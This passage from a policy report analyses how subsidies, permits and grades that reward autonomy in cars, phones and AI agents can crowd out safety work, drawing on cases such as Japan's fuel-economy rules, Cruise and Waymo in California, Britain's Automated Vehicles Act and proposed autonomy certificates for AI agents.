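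Japan had a reason to set easier targets for heavy cars, which would have to improve much more than light ones to meet a single target. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rules were more efficient than a single fixed target, although the added weight cancelled part of the gain. A fixed target was even more efficient if companies could trade credits, because those that could save fuel cheaply then saved more of it.

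The driving ranges of Chinese electric car models sold in 19 cities between 2010 and 2015 also clustered just above the subsidy thresholds, especially at 150 km.

### From energy grades to autonomy grades

The Japanese study is good evidence that carmakers can aim very precisely at a threshold when doing so is profitable. A company trying to reach device grade L3 could likewise add just enough memory and tool use to pass. The easiest way to reach an SAE level may be to narrow the conditions in which a system works. The 10% figure does not apply to autonomy grades, because adding weight to a car is far easier than building a reliable Level 3 system.

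The battery subsidy is also closer to an autonomy reward because it paid for performance and left safety mostly to separate rules, even though better performance called for more safety work. A payment for a higher autonomy level would do the same if it ignored the safeguards needed to replace the person's attention. The comparison is limited because adding nickel makes a battery less stable, while a system that takes over from a distracted driver may prevent crashes. Also, laboratories could measure energy density, whereas a manufacturer assigns its own SAE level.

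Replacing the thresholds with a gradual payment would help with only part of this. Suppose China's 2018 subsidy for a 300 km car had risen in a straight line from 27,000 yuan at 105 Wh/kg to 54,000 at 160. Each extra watt-hour per kilogram would have been worth about 490 yuan. Going from 119 to 120 would not have earned a maker 18,000 yuan, and makers would have had no reason to stop at 120. But a maker would still have earned 27,000 yuan more by going from 105 to 160, and nothing more by fitting a better fire barrier.

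Autonomy levels don't allow even this partial remedy, because SAE defines no level between Level 2 and Level 3. A gradual payment would have to follow something that varies continuously, such as the rate of crashes or failed tasks. Gradual payments would also make distortion harder to detect. Ito and Sallee could see what Japanese carmakers were doing because the cars clustered at particular weights. The American fuel-economy rules changed smoothly with a car's size, so a maker that enlarged its cars to get an easier target would leave no such cluster.

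## When payment for a higher level draws effort away from safety

A payer who rewards one kind of work and ignores another, as China did with its battery subsidy, can be worse off than one who offers no bonus. In a 1991 paper about employees and contractors, two economists worked out when this happens.

### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher who wants the bonus may spend less time on those. Similarly, a factory that pays workers by the piece may get more pieces but of lower quality if it can't easily inspect them.

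Suppose a school can measure basic skills but not thinking skills, and its teachers would teach some of both without a bonus. Leaving out an adjustment for financial risk, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is

bonus = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂.

*B*₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and *B*₂ is the value of one more unit on thinking skills. A teacher takes *s* units of effort away from thinking skills for each unit added to basic skills. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and *s* is 0.5, the best bonus is 6, even though the extra work on basic skills is worth 10. If *B*₂ were 25, the formula would give −2.5, and the school would do better to offer no bonus.

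Work on one task may also make the other easier. If pupils who read well are easier to teach to think, *s* is negative. With *s* at −0.5 and the other original values, the best bonus rises to 14. Paying for the measured task then also improves the unmeasured one.

In their starkest result, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can tell whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that a fixed price is better than any bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The proof relies on strong assumptions: the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, time spent on one task takes time away from the other, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured work.

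Rewards for autonomy only partly meet these conditions. Engineers who could build an undo function or a better driver alert may have to work on the next grade instead. But unlike a teacher, whose hours are limited, a company can hire more engineers. Some work also improves both autonomy and safety, since a sensor that lets a car drive itself can help it avoid a pedestrian. Safeguards can also be measured, as Euro NCAP and IIHS both score them, so a payer that ignores them usually does so by choice.

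### A worked example

Suppose a higher grade would bring a maker *R* million yuan in subsidies and extra sales. The capability needed to reach the grade costs 80 million. Safeguards cost another 60 million and prevent 100 million of harm, but don't affect the grade. Without them, the maker bears a share *k* of that harm through compensation, penalties and lost sales, and other people bear the rest. These figures are invented.

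The maker earns nothing if it doesn't launch. Otherwise its profit, in millions of yuan, is

without safeguards: *R* − 80 − 100*k*

with safeguards: *R* − 80 − 60 = *R* − 140.

At *R* = 200, the maker earns 120 − 100*k* without safeguards and 60 with them, so it leaves them out if *k* is below 0.6. At *R* = 100, it would lose 40 million by launching with safeguards, and would profit without them only if *k* is below 0.2.

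| Maker's share of the harm | *R* = 100 | *R* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Launches without safeguards | Launches without safeguards |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Does not launch | Launches without safeguards |
| Above 0.6 | Does not launch | Launches with safeguards |

Doubling the reward therefore increases both unsafe and safe launches. If a hundred makers had values of *k* spread evenly from 0 to 1, unsafe launches would rise from 20 to 60 and safe ones from 0 to 40.

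Whether a maker launches depends on the size of the reward, but once the reward is large enough to cover both costs, whether the product has safeguards depends only on *k*. A maker adds them if its share of the harm, 100*k*, is more than the 60 million they cost. Cutting the reward from 200 to 150 would not lead any maker to add them. Spending 60 million to prevent 100 million of harm is always worthwhile for society, but a maker that bears half the harm saves itself only 50 million.

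So far the reward has not drawn effort away from safety, because the maker can pay for both kinds of work. The result changes if the two kinds of work compete for time. Suppose adding safeguards delays the launch, so a rival launches first and the maker loses a tenth of the reward. Its profit with safeguards is then 0.9*R* − 140. At *R* = 200, the maker leaves safeguards out if *k* is below 0.8. At *R* = 400, it leaves them out unless it bears all the harm. A larger reward now makes each maker less likely to build safeguards, as in the case of the teachers.

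The opposite happens if the two kinds of work overlap. If building the capability already required half of the safeguard work, adding the rest would cost only 30 million. At *R* = 200 and with no loss from delay, a maker would then add safeguards whenever *k* was above 0.3.

In practice, *k* also depends on whether anyone finds out about the harm. A company that would pay in full if caught, but expects to be caught only half the time, has a *k* of 0.5.

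### California's robotaxi permits

California offers a real test because two companies there got the same reward on the same day. A robotaxi company in the state needs permission from the DMV to run its cars on public roads and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers and charge them.

The California Public Utilities Commission's pilot permits, which date from 2018, don't allow companies to charge fares. In 2020 the commission created deployment permits, which allow fares with or without a safety driver (an employee who sits in the car ready to take over). Companies could therefore charge fares without removing the driver, but removing the driver saved them wages.

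On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Before the vote, both companies could charge anywhere in the city if a safety driver was present, and they could offer driverless rides for free. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (CPUC, 2023).

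Cruise had good reason to want the fares. Walford, in an article that quotes critics of the permits at length, put the company's losses at $611 million in the second quarter of 2023. Cruise expected $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

To qualify, a company needed a DMV permit and a plan for protecting passengers, including how they could reach the company during a ride and what it would do about a hostile person. Cruise's approval, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), acknowledges that the rules set no specific criteria for how well the cars must operate and do not make a permit depend on past performance. The CPUC also declined to limit the size of the fleet, because it considered the cars' technical safety the DMV's responsibility.

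San Francisco objected. The city had identified 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars from emergency calls in the last seven months of 2022, and said that most involved Cruise. Cars had blocked buses and trams, and one had run over a fire hose. City officials wanted Cruise to publish performance figures before it expanded, add cars gradually and stay out of the city centre at busy times. The CPUC called the incidents concerning but considered them too anecdotal to change its decision.

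The city also calculated that Cruise's rate of injury crashes was much higher than that of human drivers. The CPUC replied that six months and about 790,000 miles of driving were too little data to support this conclusion. The objection was fair because, at the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in San Francisco, people driving that distance would have about five injury crashes, and a few more or fewer would greatly change the comparison.

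But the same shortage of data made it impossible to show that Cruise was as safe as a human driver. The CPUC was encouraged that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its driverless permit, none of which caused injuries. Commissioner John Reynolds admitted that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers. The companies could therefore receive the reward before anyone knew whether their cars were safe enough to deserve it.

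### Cruise's suspension and closure

Cruise kept its new permission for 75 days. In August 2023 one of its cars collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported. On 2 October, another Cruise car struck a woman whom a hit-and-run driver had just hit. It then dragged her about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

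The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The department's two main reasons, quoted in Times of San Diego, were that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Under the CPUC's rules, a DMV suspension automatically ends a company's right to carry passengers, so Cruise also lost its fare revenue.

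General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had done great damage, but it probably wasn't the only reason Cruise closed.

The fares gave Cruise a reason to put more cars on the road, but it's not clear that they led it to deploy too early. Cruise was already allowed to run driverless cars throughout San Francisco at all hours, as long as it didn't charge, so the car in the October crash might have been there without the new permit. A human driver caused the first impact in that crash. No public evidence shows that Cruise dropped a particular safeguard to start charging sooner.

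The reward may have had more influence on what Cruise did after the crash. A company with a valuable permit has more to lose by telling the regulator everything. If it expects to get away with hiding the details, its *k* is lower than lawmakers intended. When the DMV found out, Cruise lost much more than it would have from the woman's injuries alone.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo received its permit under the same 2020 decision (CPUC, *Resolution TL-19144*, 2023). San Francisco challenged that permit too, complaining that driverless cars had interfered with emergency workers more than 50 times by 7 August 2023 and that the CPUC had imposed no conditions on Waymo to prevent this (challenge published by SFMTA, the city's transport agency).

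Waymo was not suspended and went on to expand. Both companies faced the same rules and the same reward, so these can't explain the difference. Waymo may have had better technology, more patient owners or a more honest relationship with the DMV, but comparing two companies can't show which of these made the difference.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

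| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These rates imply that Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. It also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

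Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records, which it compares with estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, since NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of them. Without this adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

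Waymo did the analysis itself, but anyone can download the data and repeat it, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. The comparison still has several limits:

- It covers only surface streets, not freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.
- Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.
- The human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted, and some had old cars. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and compared Waymo with newer cars as well. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.
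- Waymo adjusts for location but not for the time of day, and the figures combine many versions of its software.
- If Waymo can't obtain the police report on a crash in time, it classes the severity as unknown, so the number of serious crashes could be slightly too low.

None of these limits seems large enough to turn an 82% reduction into an increase. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries on city streets is strong, and much stronger than any evidence the CPUC had in 2023.

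### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Crash rates don't measure everything that can go wrong. In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. The company paused freeway trips and resumed them in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*). In November, three more cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past police officers holding back traffic.

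The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

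Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

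NHTSA is also checking whether an earlier recall worked. *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) covered the opening of that inquiry in early November. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the update. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

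These problems do not contradict the crash data. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the violation does not appear in the injury figures, and the comparison excludes freeway driving. A company judged mainly on injury crashes could neglect such behaviour, just as a teacher might neglect material that isn't on the test. There is no evidence that Waymo did so deliberately. The DMV's ban discourages such neglect, because Waymo lost its freeway trips over incidents that injured no one.

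### The argument that delay costs lives

If robotaxis are much safer than human drivers, delaying them also leads to injuries. Waymo's figures imply about 500 fewer injury crashes in the San Francisco Bay Area alone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some of those crashes would probably have happened if the CPUC had refused in 2023 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides until they could prove their safety. Despite what happened with Cruise, the decision to let both companies charge may well have reduced the total number of injuries.

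Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that modelled the effect of launching cars only slightly safer than human drivers. RAND found that this would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes a year on trips that robotaxis could take over. A company can launch now and cut those crashes by 10%, or wait five years and cut them by 90%. If it launches now, it prevents 100 crashes a year, or 500 in total, before the better system arrives. It may also improve its system faster by learning from real traffic. But if a scandal from the early launch kept the better system off the road for a year, 900 preventable crashes would happen, more than the 500 the early launch had prevented.

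The argument also applies to the example in yuan. Suppose the product would prevent 150 million of harm by replacing worse human drivers. Even without safeguards, it would prevent 50 million more harm than it caused. At *R* = 100, a maker with a *k* above 0.2 would not launch, and society would lose that benefit. A larger reward could therefore be worthwhile even if some makers skipped the safeguards. But spending 60 million on safeguards would prevent another 100 million of harm, so an unsafe launch would be better than no launch but worse than a safe one.

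Robotaxis may attract people who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. That would reduce the benefit but is unlikely to reverse it. The human rate of injury crashes is 5.6 times Waymo's, so Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

A more serious problem is that the argument holds only if a company's cars are safer than the drivers they replace, and in August 2023 the CPUC did not have the data to tell. The argument is also much weaker for Level 2, where a safety gain is still unproven. It is weaker too for a phone that books a train by itself, because the phone does not replace anything as dangerous as a human driver.

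### The cases compared

| Case | What earns the reward | Who pays | Who bears the harm | Do safeguards count? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's names in California | The maker's own claims | Buyers | Drivers and other road users; Tesla after some lawsuits | No | Tesla changed the names but kept most of the money |
| Mercedes and BMW Level 3 | Government approval | Buyers | Victims and insurers; the maker if there is a defect | Yes, approval requires them | Both returned to Level 2 |
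| Level 2 advertising in China | Claims such as "L2.9" | Buyers | Mostly drivers and other road users | No | The ministry restricted the wording |
| China's Level 3 pilot | Government approval | Few customers so far | Makers, operators and road users | Yes | 49 cars, none sold privately |
| Shanghai's Level 4 targets | Trips and freight | Customers; the city allows fewer staff | Operators and road users | Yes, but not towards the targets | No known early launch |
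| China's device grades | Completing tasks | Buyers; subsidies are only a proposal | Mostly owners | Apparently very little | 66 of 70 listed products got device grade L3 |
| Euro NCAP | Assistance, capped by driver engagement | Buyers, if they use the ratings | Drivers and other road users | Yes | Some makers improved; Tesla changed little |
| IIHS | Safeguards alone | Buyers, if they use the ratings | Drivers and other road users | Nothing else counts | None of 14 systems rated good |
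| China's appliance subsidy | Energy efficiency | Government | Little safety harm | Not relevant | Rewarded a public benefit directly |
| China's battery subsidy | Energy density, among other things | Government | Owners; makers through recalls | Only as a minimum | Denser batteries; effect on fires unknown |
| Japan's fuel-economy rules | Fuel economy for a given weight | Regulator, through easier targets | The public | No | Makers added weight to about 10% of vehicles |
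| California's robotaxis | Permission to charge without a driver | Passengers | Road users; the company | Yes, but with no required safety result | The DMV suspended Cruise; Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes |

The best evidence that companies change their products to earn a reward comes from batteries in China and car weights in Japan. The evidence that rewards for autonomy have caused injuries is much weaker. Cruise is the closest case, but it could run driverless cars before it could charge for all its rides.

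The cases also differ in how much of the harm the company bears. Chinese carmakers that hint at Level 3 have had a low *k* because the driver usually takes the blame. Mercedes had to pay for safeguards and then found too few customers, so it resembled a maker that can't cover the cost of safeguards at *R* = 100. A robotaxi company has no driver to blame and can lose its whole business if the DMV suspends it. Its *k* should therefore be high, but only if the DMV learns what its cars have done.

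## Ways to separate payment from autonomy

In the worked example, a reward of 200 million yuan led a maker to leave out safeguards whenever it bore less than 60% of the harm. A government can change this result by changing what the maker has to do to earn the reward, or by making the maker bear more of the harm.

### A safety floor

With a safety floor, a maker without safeguards would miss the minimum safety result and get no reward for the 80 million yuan it spent on capability. With safeguards it would still earn 60 million yuan, so it would add them even if it bore none of the harm.

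This assumes that the test catches every unsafe product. Suppose an unsafe product passes with probability *q*, and the maker bears none of the harm and doesn't launch if the product fails. Its expected profit without safeguards is 200*q* − 80, which is more than 60 only if *q* is above 0.7. Even a fairly crude test would be enough, as long as the maker can't keep retaking it. A product with a 40% chance of passing each time would pass at least one of three independent tries 78% of the time.

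Deciding what to test is harder. China's battery subsidy had a safety minimum, but the ministries suspended the nail-penetration test. A minimum also gives makers no reason to exceed it.

A subsidy office also controls only part of the reward. Suppose 150 of the 200 million comes from customers who are impressed by the grade, and only 50 million from the subsidy. A maker that skipped the safeguards and lost the subsidy would still earn 70 − 100*k*, so it would skip them if *k* was below 0.1. The safeguards cost 60 million, so a maker that bears none of the harm will use them only if more than 60 million of its reward depends on safety. A government has more influence if it also controls permission to sell or the right to use a valuable name, and Britain plans to control both.

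### The British standard for authorisation

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car to drive itself only if it passes a "self-driving test". The maker must have designed the car so that nobody has to watch the road and be ready to step in immediately. The car must also be able to travel this way safely and legally in specified places and conditions. The design requirement resembles an SAE level, but SAE levels don't require proof that the car is safe. A Level 2 car can't pass, however well it drives, because its driver has to watch the road.

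The transport secretary has to judge safety using a statement of principles approved by Parliament. Under the Act, the purpose of the principles must be to make cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In June 2026 the transport department published a draft of the principles in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), with "careful and competent" as the minimum. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while distracted or drunk.

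The department decided against a stricter standard because nobody had defined one, and because going beyond the planned UN rules could delay useful cars. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported "careful and competent" and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small to provide enough data in the next few years, and crash figures are available only after a car is on the road. The draft has ten principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, responding to the emergency services and staying within the car's limits. Examiners can test behaviour before a car goes on sale. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that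 driving examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the country's training programme for examiners.

This is a sensible way to set a minimum standard when crash data are scarce, but it assumes that a car that behaves well in front of an examiner will be safe on the road. Such a car can still crash too often, for example because of a rare fault. The Act therefore requires the transport secretary to monitor authorised cars and publish a report every year. The draft principles also leave out the moment when a Level 3 car hands control back to a person. Other rules under the Act must give that person enough time to take over and ensure that the car copes safely if nobody responds.

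### A capped score

A payer could turn Euro NCAP's cap into a formula for money. If a product earns up to 100 points for automation (*A*) and up to 100 for safeguards (*S*), the reward in the example would be

reward = 200 million × min(*A*, *S*) / 100.

A maker with full marks for automation and none for safeguards gets nothing. If the 60 million yuan of safeguards earn 100 points at a steady rate, each point costs the maker 0.6 million yuan and brings in 2 million. The maker therefore keeps adding safeguards until it has all 100 points, whatever the value of *k*. This is the cap's advantage over a floor, which stops paying for improvement once a product has passed.

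However, the cap's effect depends on how points are assigned. Someone has to decide how many points an undo function is worth compared with planning a trip, and makers will lobby for the safeguards they find cheapest. A good score must also be worth enough money to makers. Tesla left easy engagement points unclaimed for years, apparently because a poor Euro NCAP grade cost it little.

### Making the maker responsible

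A law can also leave the reward alone and raise *k*, the maker's share of the harm, above 0.6.

The British Act does this by requiring a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for each authorised car and keep it up to the standard. If the car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, the transport secretary can order the company to fix the problem, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. Regulations may link the maximum penalty to the company's turnover. The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic offence, and can suspend it while officials are still investigating.

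The Act protects the person in the driver's seat from criminal charges over the way an authorised car drives itself. If a woman is reading while her car drives itself through a red light, she has committed no offence. If the car asks her to take over and she ignores it, the protection ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out, unless the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response.

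The protection also covers only the manner of driving, not the driver's condition or qualifications, so she can't use it to excuse being drunk. She is still responsible for unpaid tolls, for choosing to leave the car badly parked, and for offences after she has tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. In court, she would have to prove that the system was driving, so she would need access to the car's data.

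These rules concern offences and penalties. Compensation for injuries falls mainly under an earlier law from 2018, which requires the car's insurer to pay the victim and lets the insurer try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Raising *k* works only if the company can pay. A start-up with 30 million yuan can't pay for 100 million yuan of harm, so its *k* is at most 0.3, however high the law sets it. The British Act requires the responsible company to have "good financial standing", which deals with this problem but makes it harder for small firms to enter the market. Officials also have to find out about the harm. If they discover only half of it, penalties would have to be twice the harm they discover to bring *k* up to 1.

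The British rules leave the driver responsible in a Level 2 car. A company could therefore avoid the new duties by hinting at a higher level without claiming it, as it could under China's draft law.

### Restricted words

From 7 January 2027, companies will commit an offence if they use any of eight terms to promote a car to British users, unless the government has authorised or listed the car as self-driving. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the terms as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". A company may still call a feature "autonomous emergency braking" if it doesn't suggest that the whole car drives itself.

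A broader offence covers any marketing likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised car can safely and legally drive itself. "Autopilot" isn't among the eight terms, but a company using it for a Level 2 car could still commit this offence. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* reports that the offence will also cover "robotaxi" and "AI driver".

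Both offences carry an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Directors and managers are also guilty if they agreed to the offence or it happened through their neglect. This personal liability could matter more to them than a fine that shareholders pay. The competition regulator can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, and can order it to compensate them without going to court first.

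A company has a defence to the confusion offence if it took all reasonable precautions and care to prevent confusion. Carmakers will probably test the limits of this defence by using disclaimers, as Tesla did in California.

Under the Act, a maker also loses the right to use the restricted terms for a car if the transport secretary suspends the car's authorisation after it goes on sale. Tesla could in principle have kept the name "Autopilot" in California by raising the car's SAE level. In Britain, it could call a car "self-driving" only if the car passed a safety test and kept meeting the standard.

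Tesla has already replaced "Full Self-Driving" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, giving up a valuable name when permission to sell was at stake. Germany's transport minister had called the old name misleading. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to win the votes that Tesla needs for approval across the European Union, so it may not be a response to the British rules.

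### Progress in Britain

No car has been authorised under the Act yet. The transport secretary can't authorise any until Parliament has approved the safety principles, and the consultation on them closed only in September 2026. The industry group ITS UK supports the draft principles, calling them "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

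Passenger services are further ahead. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses began on 15 May 2026, and that companies could apply to join a pilot a week later. The section of the Act that sets penalties for breaking permit conditions did not take effect with the rest of the scheme.

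London's first robotaxi service doesn't use these permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and the British company Wayve run it under ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this was still the case on 1 November, with the full rules planned for 2027.

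National government grants the permits, but it must get consent for a taxi-style service from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. If the authority doesn't reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should eventually control the permits itself. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will apply to London's streets. The doubt is reasonable, and the draft principles require comparisons with human drivers to be made in similar places and conditions.

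Britain has made the most complete attempt to tie permission, responsibility and advertising to the same safety test, but there is no evidence yet of how companies respond to it.

### Payment held back until results arrive

A payer can also withhold part of the reward until the product has been in use for a while. Building clients often withhold a few percent of the price until the builder has fixed any defects. From 2019, to discourage fraud, China's electric-vehicle programme paid part of the subsidy for fleet vehicles after registration and the rest once the vehicle had driven 20,000 km. This requirement showed that the vehicle was being used but did not test whether it was safe.

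In the worked example, suppose the payer holds back 70 of the 200 million yuan and keeps it if the product causes harm. If officials detect the harm with probability *p* and the maker otherwise bears none of it, the maker's expected profit is

without safeguards: 120 − 70*p*

with safeguards: 60.

The maker adds safeguards only if officials detect the harm more than six times in seven (*p* > 6/7). If the payer holds back 100 million, detecting it more than 60% of the time is enough. Wrongly withholding the money from makers of safe products also weakens the incentive. If they lost the 70 million one time in ten, officials would have to detect harm from unsafe products about 96% of the time.

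Waiting also reduces the value of the money. At 8% annual interest, 70 million yuan in two years is worth about 60 million today, so even if detection were certain, the money would barely cover the cost of the safeguards. The payer could fix this by adding interest, but a small firm might still run out of cash before the money arrived.

A holdback is most useful where harm is visible. A regulator will hear about most serious robotaxi crashes, but may never learn that a phone deleted someone's photographs. Companies also have a reason to hide incidents until they receive the withheld money, so the payer needs its own access to the records.

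### Certificates that set a maximum

An ordinary grade shows buyers how much a product can do without them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a certificate for AI agents, which are software that uses AI models to take actions such as browsing websites or running code. The certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step.

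Their five levels depend on the user's role. The examples in the table are based on theirs, in which a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. The level numbers don't correspond to the device grades or driving levels.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
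| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

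A government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues suggest the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as possible issuers. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. The issuer would then run private tests. The certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. Small changes could get a quicker review.

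### How to test a safe maximum

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks, first giving only approvals, then also advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Testing a level 1 agent could take five rounds, so testers might save money by starting at the level they expect.

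This measures how much help an agent needs, not the highest level of autonomy at which it is safe. An incompetent agent that deletes files without asking might get a low level because it needs constant help to finish its tasks. A certificate based on that result would not show the main danger, which is that the agent acts without permission.

An issuer would therefore need another test, with tasks that tempt the agent to do something it should ask about first. If the agent completes 300 independent tasks like this without an unauthorised action, the issuer can be 95% confident that it would take one in fewer than about 1% of similar tasks. The issuer would also have to set an acceptable failure rate for each level, based on the damage the agent could do. For example, an agent that sorts holiday photographs can have more freedom than one that runs a company's payments.

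Asking for approval may not add much safety if users agree to everything. Feng and colleagues argue that, among agents that could earn money by themselves, a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user only has to click "approve".

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, lists the five levels alongside scales based on the agent's role and on its performance. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the levels and asks for stricter controls at higher ones. This makes a higher level more burdensome for the developer, the opposite of a graded subsidy. But nobody is known to issue the certificates, and neither work shows that the testing process would work.

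Certificates that set a maximum level of autonomy could also encourage developers to seek a higher maximum. If buyers preferred agents with a level 5 certificate, developers would try to get one even for jobs where users should stay involved. An issuer could discourage this by certifying an agent for a named task, for example "may book travel, with approval before payment", and keeping the level number out of advertising.

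### The designs at a reward of 200 million

The table applies each design to a maker that would otherwise bear none of the harm. For the maximum level, it assumes that a maker without safeguards spends the same 80 million on capability but can sell its product only at a lower level.

| Design | When the maker adds safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the level alone | Never | Ignores safety |
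| Safety floor | If an unsafe product passes less than 70% of the time | No reward above the minimum |
| Capped score | Always, if the points measure real safeguards | Makers look for cheap points |
| Responsibility for harm | If the law raises *k* above 0.6 | Needs detection and a company that can pay |
| Holdback of 70 million | If officials detect harm more than six times in seven | Slow, and hard on small firms |
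| Maximum level | If the lower level earns less than 140 million | Can become a prize |

The floor and the cap work best because they don't rely on finding harm after it has happened. But they need a good test, so it makes sense to combine them with a holdback or legal responsibility, which can cover some of what the test misses.

### A different subsidy for device grade L3

Suppose a Chinese city wants to pay buyers up to 200 yuan more for a phone at device grade L3 than for one at L2. The national test allows three attempts at each task and apparently gives no credit for an undo function. The city could keep the national grade as an entry requirement and have a laboratory run four more tests:

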